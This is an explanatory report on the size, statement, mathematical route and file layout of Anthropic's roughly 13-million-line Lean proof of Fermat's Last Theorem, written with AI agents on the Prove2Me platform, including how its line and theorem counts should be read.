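# The size and structure of Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

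## What was released, and what a reader needs to know first

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. When n = 2, there are infinitely many solutions, such as 3² + 4² = 5². Pierre de Fermat wrote the claim in the margin of a book around 1637 and added that the margin was too small for his proof. Nobody found a proof for more than 350 years. Andrew Wiles presented one in 1993, but two months into the review, a reviewer's question exposed a gap. Wiles spent a year repairing it, first alone and then with his former student Richard Taylor. The version he published in 1995 is 129 pages long and depends on many earlier results.

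On 4 September 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the AI model Claude, released a proof of the same theorem. Claude wrote the proof in a programming language called Lean, and a computer has checked it down to the axioms. It is the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. It is about 13 million lines long, which Anthropic says makes it the largest proof anyone has constructed in Lean.

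The code is in a public GitHub repository, anthropics/fermats-last-theorem. The repository also contains a short README, a file called PROOF-PATH.md that explains how strong a version of each famous theorem along the way Claude proved, and HTML pages for exploring the proof in a browser. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who has led a human effort to formalize the theorem since 2024, found these pages easier to use than opening the files in Lean, which was sluggish even on a machine with 500 gigabytes of memory. He described the release on his blog the same day, in Xena's *FLT* (2026). The release also includes a written walk-through of the proof and Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline with excerpts from Claude's reasoning. The excerpts are working notes, some containing mistakes that Claude corrects a few lines later, and Anthropic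 has not independently verified the mathematics in them.

### Formalization, Lean and the kernel

Formalization means rewriting a mathematical proof so that a computer can check every step. A journal proof leaves out steps the author trusts the reader to fill in, and it can cite published results. A formal proof must include every step, and every result it uses must also be formally proved. This work is slow when people do it. Bailey (2026), in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem*, gives the example of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, a leading journal hesitated over it, and the formal version he then organised took from 2003 to 2014.

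Lean is a programming language and a proof assistant, a program for writing and checking formal proofs. Every object in Lean has a type. For example, the number 5 has the type "natural number". Statements are types too, and a proof of a statement is an object of that type. The platform where Claude did this work, described in *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), uses this fact to check proofs, accepting a submitted proof only if its type matches the target statement.

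Checking a proof therefore means checking a type. A small part of Lean, called the kernel, does this check, which determines whether Lean accepts the proof. The rest of Lean, including the automation that helps find proofs, can be as complicated as its developers like, because the kernel still checks every proof it produces.

Lean has had bugs, though. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one, present in every stable version up to 4.33.1 and since patched, that made a bogus proof of this theorem appear to have been checked. Such bugs are a reason to check a proof of this size with a second program. Anthropic had it checked with nanoda, a separately written kernel, which accepted every declaration.

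While a proof is unfinished, its author can write `sorry` in place of a missing part. Lean gives a warning and continues as if the part were there. This helps with planning because one person can use a theorem before another has proved it. A finished proof must contain no `sorry`, and Claude's contains none.

A finished proof must also be open about its axioms, the statements that Lean takes without proof. Otherwise an author could declare Fermat's Last Theorem an axiom and be done in a line. Lean has three standard ones:

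- `propext` makes two statements equal when each implies the other.
- `Classical.choice` picks an element from any collection known to be non-empty, and brings with it the ordinary rule that every statement is either true or false.
- `Quot.sound` serves for grouping objects together. When a mathematician decides to treat 1/2 and 2/4 as the same number, this axiom turns "equivalent" into "equal".

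According to Anthropic, Claude's proof depends only on these three axioms. The same check would reveal a hidden `sorry`, because Lean records any use of `sorry` as an additional axiom.

### The statement, symbol by symbol

The kernel checks that a proof matches a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Chen and colleagues warn that a machine-written statement can miss a hypothesis, or be empty of content, and still have a valid proof. For the final theorem, a reader can check this by reading its statement, which Asher (2026) reproduces in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, an audit of the released code. The left column below, read from top to bottom, is the whole statement.

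| Lean code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `theorem fermat_last_theorem` | What follows is a theorem, and this is its name. |
| `(n : ℕ)` | Let n be a natural number. The colon means "has the type", and ℕ is the type of natural numbers. |
| `(hn : 3 ≤ n)` | Assume that n is at least 3. The assumption gets a name, `hn`, so that the proof can refer to it. |
| `(a b c : ℕ)` | Let a, b and c be natural numbers. |
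| `(ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b) (hc : 0 < c)` | Assume that all of them are positive. |
| `:` | The assumptions end here and the conclusion begins. |
| `a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n` | aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. |

The proof follows this statement in the file. The positivity assumptions are needed because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ would otherwise be a counterexample. The statement doesn't depend on any of Claude's definitions, so a reader who accepts these lines, the axioms and the kernel doesn't need to trust the 13 million lines in between. The statements of the intermediate theorems do depend on Claude's definitions, and Asher found that several are narrower than the published results they are named after, or phrased differently.

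The symbols are defined in Lean and in Mathlib, the main community library of mathematics in Lean. Contributors review each change to Mathlib before it goes in. Claude's proof builds on Mathlib and is more than five times its size, largely because Mathlib lacked much of what Wiles's argument needs, such as Hecke algebras and Néron models. Mathlib has its own statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, without a proof, and the released code derives that version too.

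### How the proof goes

Wiles's proof draws on number theory, geometry, commutative algebra and harmonic analysis, according to Lean's page about Buzzard's project at Imperial College. Mathematicians have since found other proofs, but all of them broadly follow the same route, through elliptic curves and modular forms, according to the *Fermat's Last Theorem Blueprint*. Claude followed Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor's 1995 exposition of the original argument, while Buzzard's project is formalizing a later route.

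Every n greater than 2 is a multiple of 4 or of an odd prime, and a solution for n gives a solution for each divisor of n, so the proof only has to rule out solutions for 4 and the odd primes. Mathlib already had a proof for 4. Claude's main argument works only for primes from 17 upwards, as Buzzard points out on Xena. For the smaller odd primes, the proof uses an earlier Lean project by other people, *Fermat's Last Theorem for regular primes*, whose theorem covers every odd prime below 37.

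If aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for such a prime p, then the equation y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ) defines an elliptic curve called the Frey curve. In an elliptic curve of this form, y² equals a cubic in x with three different roots, and a geometric rule lets one add two points to get a third. Every elliptic curve has a discriminant, a number whose prime factors are the primes at which the curve degenerates. The Frey curve's discriminant is (abc)²ᵖ divided by 2⁸, so each of its odd prime factors occurs to a power divisible by p. This is very unusual for a discriminant, and the rest of the proof shows that it cannot happen.

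The next ingredient is a Galois representation. It comes from the points on the curve that give zero when one adds p copies of the same point together. There are p² of these points, and they form a two-dimensional grid in which one counts modulo p. Their coordinates are algebraic numbers, which are roots of polynomials with rational coefficients. The algebraic numbers have symmetries, ways of rearranging them that respect addition and multiplication. Each symmetry also rearranges the p² points, and one can write that rearrangement as a 2 × 2 matrix modulo p. The rule that assigns a matrix to each symmetry is the curve's mod p representation. It is irreducible if no line in the grid stays in place under all the symmetries. The Frey curve's representation is irreducible because otherwise the curve or a close relative of it would have a point of order p with rational coordinates, which a 1977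 theorem of Barry Mazur rules out.

A modular form is a function on the upper half of the complex plane with very many symmetries. A whole number called the level determines which symmetries it has. The proof needs only cusp forms of weight 2, which have series expansions a₁q + a₂q² + a₃q³ + ⋯. An elliptic curve is modular if there is a cusp form of this kind whose coefficient of q^ℓ equals ℓ + 1 minus the number of points on the curve modulo ℓ, for nearly every prime ℓ.

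Wiles's main contribution was to prove that the Frey curve is modular, and his argument starts with the prime 3. The Langlands–Tunnell theorem shows that the curve's mod 3 representation, when it is irreducible, comes from a modular form. A modularity lifting theorem then uses this to show that the curve itself is modular. The core of that theorem is the equality of two rings, R = T. Roughly, R describes all the representations of a suitable kind that agree with the given one modulo 3, and T describes those that come from modular forms. If the rings are equal, all of these representations are modular, including the one that comes from the curve. When the mod 3 representation is not irreducible enough for this argument, Wiles used a second curve that has the same mod 5 representation as the first and behaves well at 3. He proved that the second curve is modular, then used the shared mod 5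 representation to prove that the first is too.

By modularity, the Frey curve has an associated modular form whose level is built from the primes that divide abc. Ken Ribet's level-lowering theorem removes primes from the level while keeping the mod p representation. It can remove an odd prime when the exponent of that prime in the curve's discriminant is divisible by p. This holds for every odd prime in the Frey curve's level, so the theorem produces a nonzero cusp form of weight 2 and level 2. No such form exists, so the assumed solution to Fermat's equation cannot exist either.

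Claude proved the theorems of Mazur, Ribet and Langlands–Tunnell only in the special cases that this proof of Fermat's Last Theorem uses. The proof is still complete, but anyone who wants to use Ribet's theorem for another purpose may find this version too narrow.

### Eleven days in August

Claude's first attempts failed. Several agents (copies of the model that work on their own with tools) made early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped cooperating. About 7% of the final proof, excluding tool-generated lines, comes from those attempts. The successful run lasted from the early hours of 7 August 2026 to 10 p.m. on 17 August. Dozens of agents worked in parallel using Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared record of which theorems still need to be proved. Prove2Me comes from the Columbia University group of Tianyi Peng, who is also a researcher at Anthropic.

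The agents wrote the statements, checked one another's statements and proved them. On the last morning, one agent approved a lemma that was false as written, but another found a counterexample before any agent had used the lemma. Their time estimates were inaccurate and mostly too long. On the morning of the fifth day, the shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's theorem, and the agents finished it that evening.

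The run used about six billion output tokens (the word fragments a language model writes) from an internal model that Anthropic calls roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* calculates that this would cost $300,000 at Fable 5.1's public price, but notes that Anthropic's own cost would be lower. Buzzard's grant is £1 million over five years.

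During the run, people wrote the one-line Lean statement of the goal, offered some encouragement, and occasionally set a priority, as when Peng told the agents to "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon". They wrote no other Lean and no mathematics. The agents started with Mathlib and the Imperial project's plan for the opening reduction, and 106 files in the release are adapted from code in that project and the one on regular primes.

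### What is left to judge

Hardly any number theorist doubted Fermat's Last Theorem before the release. Buzzard, who is warier of the literature than most of his colleagues, says he was already 99.9% confident in the proof. He writes on Xena that mathematicians learn "essentially nothing" about the mathematics from the release, but he is impressed that machines could formalize thousands of pages of hard literature in eleven days.

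Someone who has downloaded the repository must therefore get most of its value from what they can do with the code. About two weeks after the run, Anthropic asked Claude to compare its proof with the Imperial project's. Claude answered that the two don't differ in correctness, since the same kernel checks both, and that "the difference is form." Claude's proof is finished and consists of tens of thousands of machine-written files, while the Imperial project is an unfinished library that people are writing for other people.

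There are three questions to ask about the code. Is it readable, so that a mathematician can follow the argument and find out what each theorem states? Is it reusable, so that another project can use one result without the other 29,510? Will all or part of it be accepted into a shared library such as Mathlib?

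## Counting the lines and the theorems

Descriptions of the release give its length as 13, 13.4, 13.5 or 14 million lines. They give the number of theorems as 29,500, 30,000 or 30,300, or the number of proved results as more than half a million. Nearly all of these figures are compatible, because people rounded differently or counted different things in the same code.

| Figure | What it counts |
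|---|---|
| about 13 million | Lines of Lean in the version that Anthropic checked in August |
| over 13.4 million | Lines in the code that Buzzard compiled |
| 13.5 million | Lines, according to Claude, about two weeks after the run |
| about 10.5 million | Lines without generated boilerplate |
| about 30,300 | Theorems that the agents had proved on Prove2Me by the end of the run |
| 29,511 | Theorems that the final proof uses |
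| about 533,000 | Local lemmas, the helper results inside the proof files |
| 60,474 | Files |
| 106 | Files adapted from other people's projects |

Anthropic's line counts leave out Mathlib, which the proof needs to run. For any Lean proof, this omission makes a large difference to the count. In a discussion on Lean's chat server about the length of a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (Pitkänen and Voss, 2025), Voss suspected that even a single theorem can depend, through earlier results, on a large percentage of Mathlib.

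### The lines

The first three figures in the table could all describe the same total. Anthropic seems to have rounded to the nearest million and Claude to one decimal place, while Buzzard wrote "over 13.4 million" on Xena. Any total between 13.45 and 13.5 million fits all three, but nobody has published the exact total. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a lecture on mathematics and AI, gives some fourteen million, which looks like 13.5 million rounded up.

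The 10.5 million is harder to pin down because Anthropic doesn't define "generated boilerplate". It probably means the preambles that Claude described when it compared its proof with the Imperial project's. These are tool-generated blocks of settings that switch off instances and simp lemmas. An instance is a fact that Lean looks up automatically, such as the fact that the real numbers form a field. A simp lemma is a rule that Lean's `simp` command applies automatically, such as replacing x + 0 with x. A file's imports affect which of them are active, so a new import can break a working proof by adding an instance or a simp lemma. The preambles contain no mathematics and are there to keep the active instances and simp lemmas fixed for each proof.

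Subtracting 10.5 million from the total leaves 2.5 to 3 million lines of boilerplate, or 19 to 22% of the total. According to Claude, the preambles take up 31% of the bytes. The two figures are consistent if preamble lines are on average 1.5 to 2 times as long as other lines.

Anthropic doesn't say whether its totals include comments or blank lines. Comments probably matter little. The agents' notes mixed mathematics with bookkeeping, and the released files leave them out, yet Buzzard still found over 13.4 million lines. Blank lines could matter more. Someone who has downloaded the repository can settle this with two commands:

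```
git ls-files -z '*.lean' | xargs -0 cat | wc -l
git ls-files -z '*.lean' | xargs -0 cat | grep -c '[^ ]'
```

The first counts every line and the second skips blank ones. Both cover only files that belong to the repository, so they exclude the copy of Mathlib that Lean downloads next to it.

### Which version the numbers describe

Anthropic's main figures describe the version it checked in August. By the end of that month, an update from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 had changed 7,620 of the 29,511 proof files. Anthropic also shortened the README before publication. The number of files hardly changed, however. Claude counted 60,474 at the end of August, and Sebastian Ullrich (2026), who co-wrote the paper that introduced Lean 4, counted 60,475 on 5 September, the day after the release.

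Anthropic's documents contain no count for any later version, and the other published counts don't include the version they belong to. Asher's audit of 6 September does identify its version, revision `aa2d8b3`, so other versions can be compared with it. In a full clone of the repository, `git diff --shortstat aa2d8b3 -- '*.lean'` prints how many Lean files and lines differ from that revision. If it prints nothing, the Lean code is the same code that Asher audited.

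Other projects have reported their size more carefully. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026), on a theorem about three-dimensional spaces, specifies in a footnote that its figures count source lines without comments, and identifies the two versions by the pull request that separates them. The repository metrics in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), on a result from quantum complexity theory, are for a snapshot of 24 June 2026 and Lean 4.31.0. Another person can repeat either count and expect the same answer. A reader who wants to quote a number for the Fermat proof should run the count and record the revision with it.

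### The theorems

Prove2Me counts anything with a theorem card as a theorem, and its total was about 30,300 when the run ended. Of these, 29,511 were in the final theorem's dependency tree, which contains every card that its proof uses directly or through other cards. The other 800 or so are also proved, but the final proof doesn't use them. In a message to the project's readers on the last night, Claude estimated that the tree had roughly 30,000 cards. The team recompiled 29,511 the next morning.

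The tree can also shrink without any proofs being lost. Anthropic's graph of the run counts only theorems in the tree, and it dips on the seventh day because the agents had changed the dependencies. Theorems that only the old route used dropped out of the count.

Inside the proof files are another 533,000 or so local lemmas. Lean's kernel checks a local lemma in the same way as a theorem with a card, so adding the two together is legitimate:

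29,511 + 533,000 ≈ 562,500 proved results.

"29,500 theorems" and "more than half a million proved results" therefore describe the same code. Whether a result counts as a theorem or a local lemma depends on how the agents divided up the work. Chen and colleagues illustrate their platform with the sensitivity conjecture, a problem about Boolean functions that Huang solved in 2019. Their proof of the main theorem imports four supporting results, each with its own card, so the total is five theorems. If an agent had put those four results inside the main proof file, the same mathematics would have counted as one theorem and four local lemmas.

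Half a million is also too high as a count of different results. Claude estimates that about 40% of the theorem statements in these files are exact copies of statements in other proof files. One basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. If the 40% figure also holds for the local lemmas alone, about 320,000 of them are different. Even this estimate is generous, because it counts the same result again whenever the wording differs slightly.

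### The averages

Using Anthropic's rounded totals, the averages are:

- 13 million lines ÷ 29,511 theorems ≈ 440 lines per theorem
- 10.5 million lines ÷ 29,511 theorems ≈ 356 lines per theorem without boilerplate
- 533,000 local lemmas ÷ 29,511 theorems ≈ 18 local lemmas per theorem
- 10.5 million lines ÷ 562,500 results ≈ 19 lines per proved result without boilerplate

With 13.45 million lines, the first average rises to 456. The last average is the most useful for picturing the code. A typical step is short, and a typical theorem with a card has 18 helper results. The 19 lines also include statements and definitions, so the average proof is even shorter.

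The files are uneven in length. The mean is about 220 lines, but Ullrich found a median of 63. He links the low median to Prove2Me's practice of giving each theorem its own file and keeping statements apart from proofs. If each of the 29,511 theorems has one file for its statement and one for its proof, those account for 59,022 of the 60,474 files, and nearly half of all files contain little more than a statement. In that case, the median falls near the border between the longer statement files and the shorter proof files, so it is a poor guide to the length of a proof.

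More than 900 files have over 1,500 lines each. They make up about 1.5% of the files and contain at least a tenth of the code.

### What came from earlier work

Anthropic's announcement, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, attributes about 7% of the non-boilerplate lines in the final proof to Claude's failed early attempts. That is roughly 735,000 lines, though "about 7%" could mean anything from 680,000 to 790,000. The figure covers only the early work that survived, and it is unknown how much more the early agents wrote and discarded.

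Dividing the length of the proof by the length of the run overstates the daily output, because it includes the 7% from earlier attempts. The eleven-day run produced at most 93% of the non-boilerplate lines, or about 9.8 million, which is still close to 900,000 a day. Anthropic has not said how long the earlier attempts took.

The contribution from people outside Anthropic is far smaller by this measure. About one file in 570, or 106 in all, was adapted from the Imperial project and from *Fermat's Last Theorem for regular primes*. Anthropic gives no line count for these files. Their importance is out of proportion to their number. Mathlib has its own proof for the exponent 3, but without the theorem on regular primes, the exponents 5, 7, 11 and 13 would not be covered. According to Claude, its treatment of deformation rings, which the equality R = T needs, also comes partly from the Imperial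 project's files.

### What a line count can measure

A line count gives an idea of how much text Lean has to process and how much a person would have to read. Someone who reviewed the code line by line, spending ten seconds on each of the 10.5 million lines and working 2,000 hours a year, would finish in about fourteen and a half years.

The line count is a much worse measure of effort. The successful run used about six billion output tokens, or roughly 600 for each non-boilerplate line it contributed to the final proof. A line of Lean usually takes a few dozen tokens at most, so most of the output must have gone into work that isn't in the repository, such as reasoning, failed proofs and reviews of other agents' statements.

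The length of a proof doesn't track its difficulty either. On the tenth day, Claude closed a step in the Langlands–Tunnell part that the agents had expected to take weeks. The 7,300-line proof passed on the first try, and the whole step took two hours and sixteen minutes, mostly because an earlier proof already contained the hard part "in disguise". That evening, Claude reported that another statement, which it had expected to be fairly hard, followed in a few lines from two lemmas the agents had already proved and a construction from that afternoon.

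Repetition also inflates the count. Claude estimates that about a fifth of all lines in the proof files, which could be as many as 2.7 million, are verbatim copies of declarations from elsewhere in the tree. If none of them overlap with the boilerplate, just under 8 million lines remain that are neither generated nor copied. This figure is rough, but it is probably closer than 13 million to what most people mean when they ask how long the proof is.

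Finally, there is style. Here are two proofs in Lean that if a equals b, then b equals a:

```lean
example (a b : ℕ) (h : a = b) : b = a := h.symm

example (a b : ℕ) (h : a = b) : b = a := by
  symm
  exact h
```

The first applies the symmetry of equality directly. The second reverses the goal and then proves it with the assumption `h`. Both prove the same thing and Lean accepts both, but the second is three times as long. Choices like this add up across half a million results, and machine-written proofs tend to be long. In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2026) trained language models to simplify such proofs because their excessive length makes them hard for people to understand. Nobody has reported how much similar simplification would shorten the Fermat proof.

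Claude was cautious about its own total for these reasons, calling it "a raw count of differently built things".

### 129 pages and 13 million lines

News coverage often compares the length of the code with the length of Wiles's proof. For example, Udinmwen (2026) is headlined *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*. Taken literally, that is about 100,000 lines per printed page.

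The 129 pages are two papers from the same issue of the *Annals of Mathematics*, 109 pages by Wiles and 20 by Taylor and Wiles. Wiles and Taylor could cite published work for everything else, but Claude could cite only what was already in Lean. For example, the 1995 argument cites a 46-page paper for Ribet's theorem, and Claude had to prove the case it needed. Mazur's 1977 paper, at 154 pages, is longer than the two 1995 papers together.

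The ten articles and surveys on the mathematics of the proof in Anthropic's reference list total 624 pages, and the list also contains two books, by Robert Langlands and Goro Shimura. The total counts some material twice, because one of the ten is the 154-page exposition that Claude followed, which retells Wiles's argument. But these works rely on earlier ones, and much of that older material was also missing from Mathlib. The "thousands of pages" that Buzzard mentions on Xena are therefore plausible. For comparison, the plan for just the first phase of his own project, which assumes results from the 1980s, has 86 pages.

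Nobody has counted the pages of published mathematics that Claude's proof covers, and counting them would be difficult because Claude often proved only a special case of a published theorem. If the number were 3,000, the proof would have about 4,300 lines per page, or 3,500 without boilerplate. That is still a lot, and some of it is repetition, but it is less than a twentieth of what the headline suggests.

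## Finding the way round the files

The code is spread over some 60,000 files because Prove2Me stores each theorem's statement separately from its proof, and the released files keep that division. Anyone who understands how the platform stores one theorem can find the others.

### A theorem card

Prove2Me's unit of work is the theorem card, which Chen and colleagues explain with a lemma from Huang's proof of the sensitivity conjecture. The lemma is about a graph, which is a finite set of points (vertices) with some pairs joined, and a symmetric matrix with a row and a column for each vertex. Every entry in the matrix is −1, 0 or 1, and the entry for two vertices that aren't joined is 0. According to the lemma, some vertex has a number of neighbours greater than or equal to the matrix's largest eigenvalue.

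The proof is short. Let λ be the largest eigenvalue of the matrix A, let x be an eigenvector for it, and let v be the vertex where x has its largest entry in absolute value. Then

|λ| · |x_v| = |Σ A_vu x_u| ≤ (number of neighbours of v) · |x_v|,

because only neighbours of v contribute to the sum, and each contributes at most |x_v|. Dividing by |x_v| gives the lemma.

Its card has three main fields. The description explains the mathematics in ordinary language. The preamble lists the files that the statement needs, in this case four from Mathlib. The formal statement is the lemma in Lean, abridged here:

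| Lean code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `theorem max_degree_ge_lambda_max` | The name of the theorem. |
| `{V : Type*} [Fintype V]` | V is a finite collection, the vertices. |
| `{A : Matrix V V ℝ} (hA : A.IsHermitian)` | A is a symmetric matrix of real numbers, indexed by the vertices. |
| `(h_entries : …)` | Every entry of A is −1, 0 or 1. |
| `(adj : V → V → Prop)` | `adj u v` means that u and v are joined. |
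| `(h_zero : …)` | If u and v are not joined, the entry for them is 0. |
| `∃ v : V, hA.eigenvalues₀ ⟨0, …⟩ ≤ …` | Some vertex v has at least as many neighbours as the largest eigenvalue. |
| `:= by sorry` | The proof is missing. |

The `sorry` at the end is deliberate and stays there even after someone has proved the lemma.

The statement describes the graph with a bare relation, `adj`, rather than Mathlib's graph type. This makes the lemma easier to apply to the sets of vertices in Huang's proof. Agents record such choices in the description field. If a statement needs a concept that Mathlib lacks, the concept goes into a separate definition file, which the preamble imports. For example, the sensitivity project has a definition file for the hypercube.

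Nobody can edit a card after publication. When an agent in the sensitivity project disproved a card called `gotsman_linial`, the agent that had proposed using it wrote a new card, `gotsman_linial_with_zero`, that included the missing boundary condition. Something similar seems to have happened often in the Fermat run. Claude's notes from the ninth day refer to "E1 ed.3" and "P2 v6", apparently the third and sixth versions of two statements.

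### The proof file

The proof goes into a separate file, which must contain a theorem called `solution`. In outline, the two files look like this:

```
-- the card
theorem max_degree_ge_lambda_max (assumptions) : conclusion := by
  sorry

-- the proof file
theorem solution (assumptions) : conclusion := by
  (the actual proof)
```

The platform compiles the proof file and accepts it if `solution` has exactly the same type as the card's theorem and the file contains no `sorry` or new axioms. The type includes the theorem's assumptions and conclusion, so an agent can't make the task easier by adding an assumption. It can, however, put helper results, called local lemmas, above `solution` in the same file.

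A card can have several proofs by different agents. It can also have a disproof, a file in which the type of `solution` is the negation of the statement. The agent uploads an explanation in ordinary language with each proof.

### Proof-sketches and the dependency graph

Huang's main theorem concerns the n-dimensional hypercube, which has 2ⁿ vertices. In any set of more than half of them, some vertex has at least √n neighbours within the set. The proof file imports four cards:

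| Import | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| `Theorems.Thm_huang_matrix_spectrum_sorted` | A certain matrix has eigenvalues √n and −√n, each occurring 2ⁿ⁻¹ times. |
| `Theorems.Thm_huangMatrix_entry_abs` | The nonzero entries of this matrix are the ones for joined vertices of the hypercube. |
| `Theorems.Thm_cauchy_interlacing_sorted` | If one deletes k rows and the matching columns of a symmetric matrix, the new largest eigenvalue is at least the old (k + 1)th largest. |
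| `Theorems.Thm_max_degree_ge_lambda_max` | The lemma above. |

To combine them, we choose 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 vertices from the set and delete the rows and columns of all 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 other vertices, so the largest eigenvalue of the remaining matrix is at least the 2ⁿ⁻¹th largest of the original one, which is √n. By the lemma, one of the chosen vertices has at least √n neighbours among the other chosen vertices.

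Chen and colleagues call a proof that imports other cards a proof-sketch. The imported cards, called its children, may still be open (not yet proved). The sketch contains no `sorry` and proves the theorem assuming its children are true. The platform marks the theorem as proved once all the children are proved. An agent can therefore prove the interlacing theorem without downloading Huang's theorem.

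The imports form the dependency graph. Several proofs can use the same card, so branches can meet lower down. The graph must not contain a loop, because two theorems whose proofs used each other could both appear proved when neither was. The recheck after the Fermat run included a test for loops.

Prove2Me's public projects, called missions, involve people more than the Fermat run did. Before a mission starts, a person must confirm its main goal, definitions and milestone lemmas. To help, an agent that sees only the Lean code translates each statement back into ordinary mathematics, and the person compares the translation with the source. In the Fermat run, the agents did this checking themselves.

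### The same pattern in the repository

The dots in a Lean import correspond to folders, so `Theorems.Thm_max_degree_ge_lambda_max` is the file `Theorems/Thm_max_degree_ge_lambda_max.lean`. The workspace that Prove2Me gives its agents has three folders:

| Folder | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Concepts that Mathlib lacks | `Def_Hypercube` |
| Theorems | Statements without proofs | `Thm_max_degree_ge_lambda_max` |
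| Solutions | Proofs | A file containing `theorem solution` |

The repository is divided the same way, with one proof file for each theorem. If each theorem also has a statement file, that leaves 1,452 other files. These would include the definitions and probably most of the files adapted from other projects.

The release can't be an exact copy of the platform's files. On Prove2Me, every statement ends in `sorry` and every proof is called `solution`. The release contains no `sorry`, and Lean can't load two files together if both define a public theorem with the same full name. Anthropic must therefore have connected the statements to their proofs and renamed the proofs or hidden their names. On the last night of the run, Claude expected that joining everything into a single Lean project would take about a week of removing duplicates. Two days later the team built that project, but much of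 the duplication is still there.

Three commands help with finding things in a downloaded copy:

```
git ls-files '*.lean' | sed 's|/[^/]*$||' | sort | uniq -c | sort -rn | head
git grep -n 'theorem fermat_last_theorem' -- '*.lean'
git grep -l 'import .*NAME' -- '*.lean'
```

The first command lists the folders with the most Lean files. If the release has kept the platform's layout, two folders should have about 29,500 files each. The second finds the final theorem. The third lists the files that import a given statement file, whose name goes in place of `NAME`. The import lines at the top of a proof file show which results the proof uses. The pages for browsing the proof are in the `html` folder.

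Anthropic's timeline also uses codes such as 62eb32c0 and labels such as N1 or WM2. The codes identify cards on Prove2Me, and the labels are the agents' nicknames for particular cards, so neither are theorem names in Lean. The code 62eb32c0 belongs to the final theorem, whose proof-sketch had a single child, `FLT.fermatLastTheorem`, with the rest of the argument below it.

### What the layout solved

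Lean compiles one file at a time and saves the result for other files to import. In an ordinary project, changing one file means recompiling every file that imports it, directly or indirectly, even if only a proof has changed. According to Chen and colleagues, earlier projects with many agents therefore had to put all changes through a single queue, which became their main bottleneck.

On Prove2Me, other files import only a result's statement, which never changes. If an agent finds a better proof of the lemma about eigenvalues, the platform compiles that one file and doesn't recompile Huang's theorem. The disadvantage is that the platform never compiles a proof together with the proofs of the results it uses, so a result marked "proved" has not been checked end to end. The team therefore had to recheck the whole tree after the run.

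The graph also records what is proved and what is open, so agents don't have to remember. The earlier attempts had ended when agents lost track of the state of the project, and Anthropic's announcement describes the graph as particularly helpful against this kind of memory loss and for letting agents work in parallel. For example, all sixteen steps of one part of the proof, the Eichler–Shimura congruence, were in place on the ninth day but still depended on an open result. The agents could leave that part alone until someone proved that result.

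It is harder to establish how much of the success was due to the layout. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia lab that Peng and Chen belong to, takes the run as evidence that the environment agents work in matters as much as the model. This is based on comparing failed attempts without Prove2Me to a successful one with it. Anthropic doesn't say whether the failed attempts used the same model or had similar resources.

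Chen and colleagues are more cautious about their own, smaller projects. In one, six agents formalized the textbook *Bandit Algorithms* in 13 days, producing 151,000 lines. An earlier project by another group needed 30,000 agent runs to produce 130,000 lines from a different textbook. But the six agents also used newer models, and Chen and colleagues write that their data can't separate the effect of the models from that of the platform. The Fermat run, which is over 80 times as long as the largest of these projects, can't separate the two effects either.

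### What the layout costs

On Prove2Me, files import a theorem's statement but not its proof, so other agents can't use the local lemmas in the proof file. Suppose an agent needs a small fact about polynomials that another agent has already proved as a local lemma. It can post the fact as a new card, copy the other agent's code or prove the fact again. A new card needs a description and usually a review by other agents, so copying or reproving a small fact is often quicker. The agent may also never learn that the lemma exists, because the platform's search covers card descriptions.

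This probably explains most of the duplication in the code. Claude's explanation is that "each card was proved in isolation". Claude estimates that about 40% of the statements and a fifth of the lines in the proof files are duplicated, and these are the only published measurements. They come from comparing proof files with one another, so they leave out the repetition that the platform requires, where every `solution` restates the theorem on its card.

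The gap between 40% of statements and 20% of lines may arise because the copied lemmas are shorter than average, or because agents often proved the same statement in different ways, so that the statement counts as a repeat but the proof doesn't. Reproving a statement wastes more work, since copying a lemma takes agents little effort. Nobody has published figures showing which was more common, or counted lemmas that state the same fact in different words.

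The repetition could also have causes other than the layout. According to DAPLab, agents duplicated work in the early attempts too, before they used Prove2Me. On Prove2Me, the agents chose what to post as a card. If they had posted every lemma that a second proof needed, the same layout would have produced much less repetition.

This command lists the theorem and lemma names that occur most often:

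```
git grep -hoE '^(private )?(theorem|lemma) [^ ]+' -- '*.lean' | sort | uniq -c | sort -rn | head
```

Comparing lemma names gives a first impression of which lemmas the agents repeated. It misses copies with new names and counts different lemmas that share a name as repeats.

### Where the mathematics is

Anthropic's picture of the plan has a coloured section for each of three core sub-theorems. Judging by the outline in the timeline, these are Mazur's theorem, the modularity of the Frey curve and Ribet's level lowering. The modularity part has three main components.

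| Part of the proof | What it shows | When the agents finished it |
|---|---|---|
| Mazur's theorem | The Frey curve's mod p representation is irreducible. | Day 5, 9:40 p.m. |
| Modularity: Langlands–Tunnell | The mod 3 representation, if irreducible, comes from a modular form. | Day 11, 11:05 a.m. |
| Modularity: 3–5 switch | The argument can use the prime 5 when 3 doesn't work. | Day 2 |
| Modularity: lifting (R = T) | The curve itself is modular. | Day 11, 10 p.m. |
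| Ribet's level lowering | The mod p representation comes from a modular form of level 2, which doesn't exist. | Day 11, 10 p.m. |

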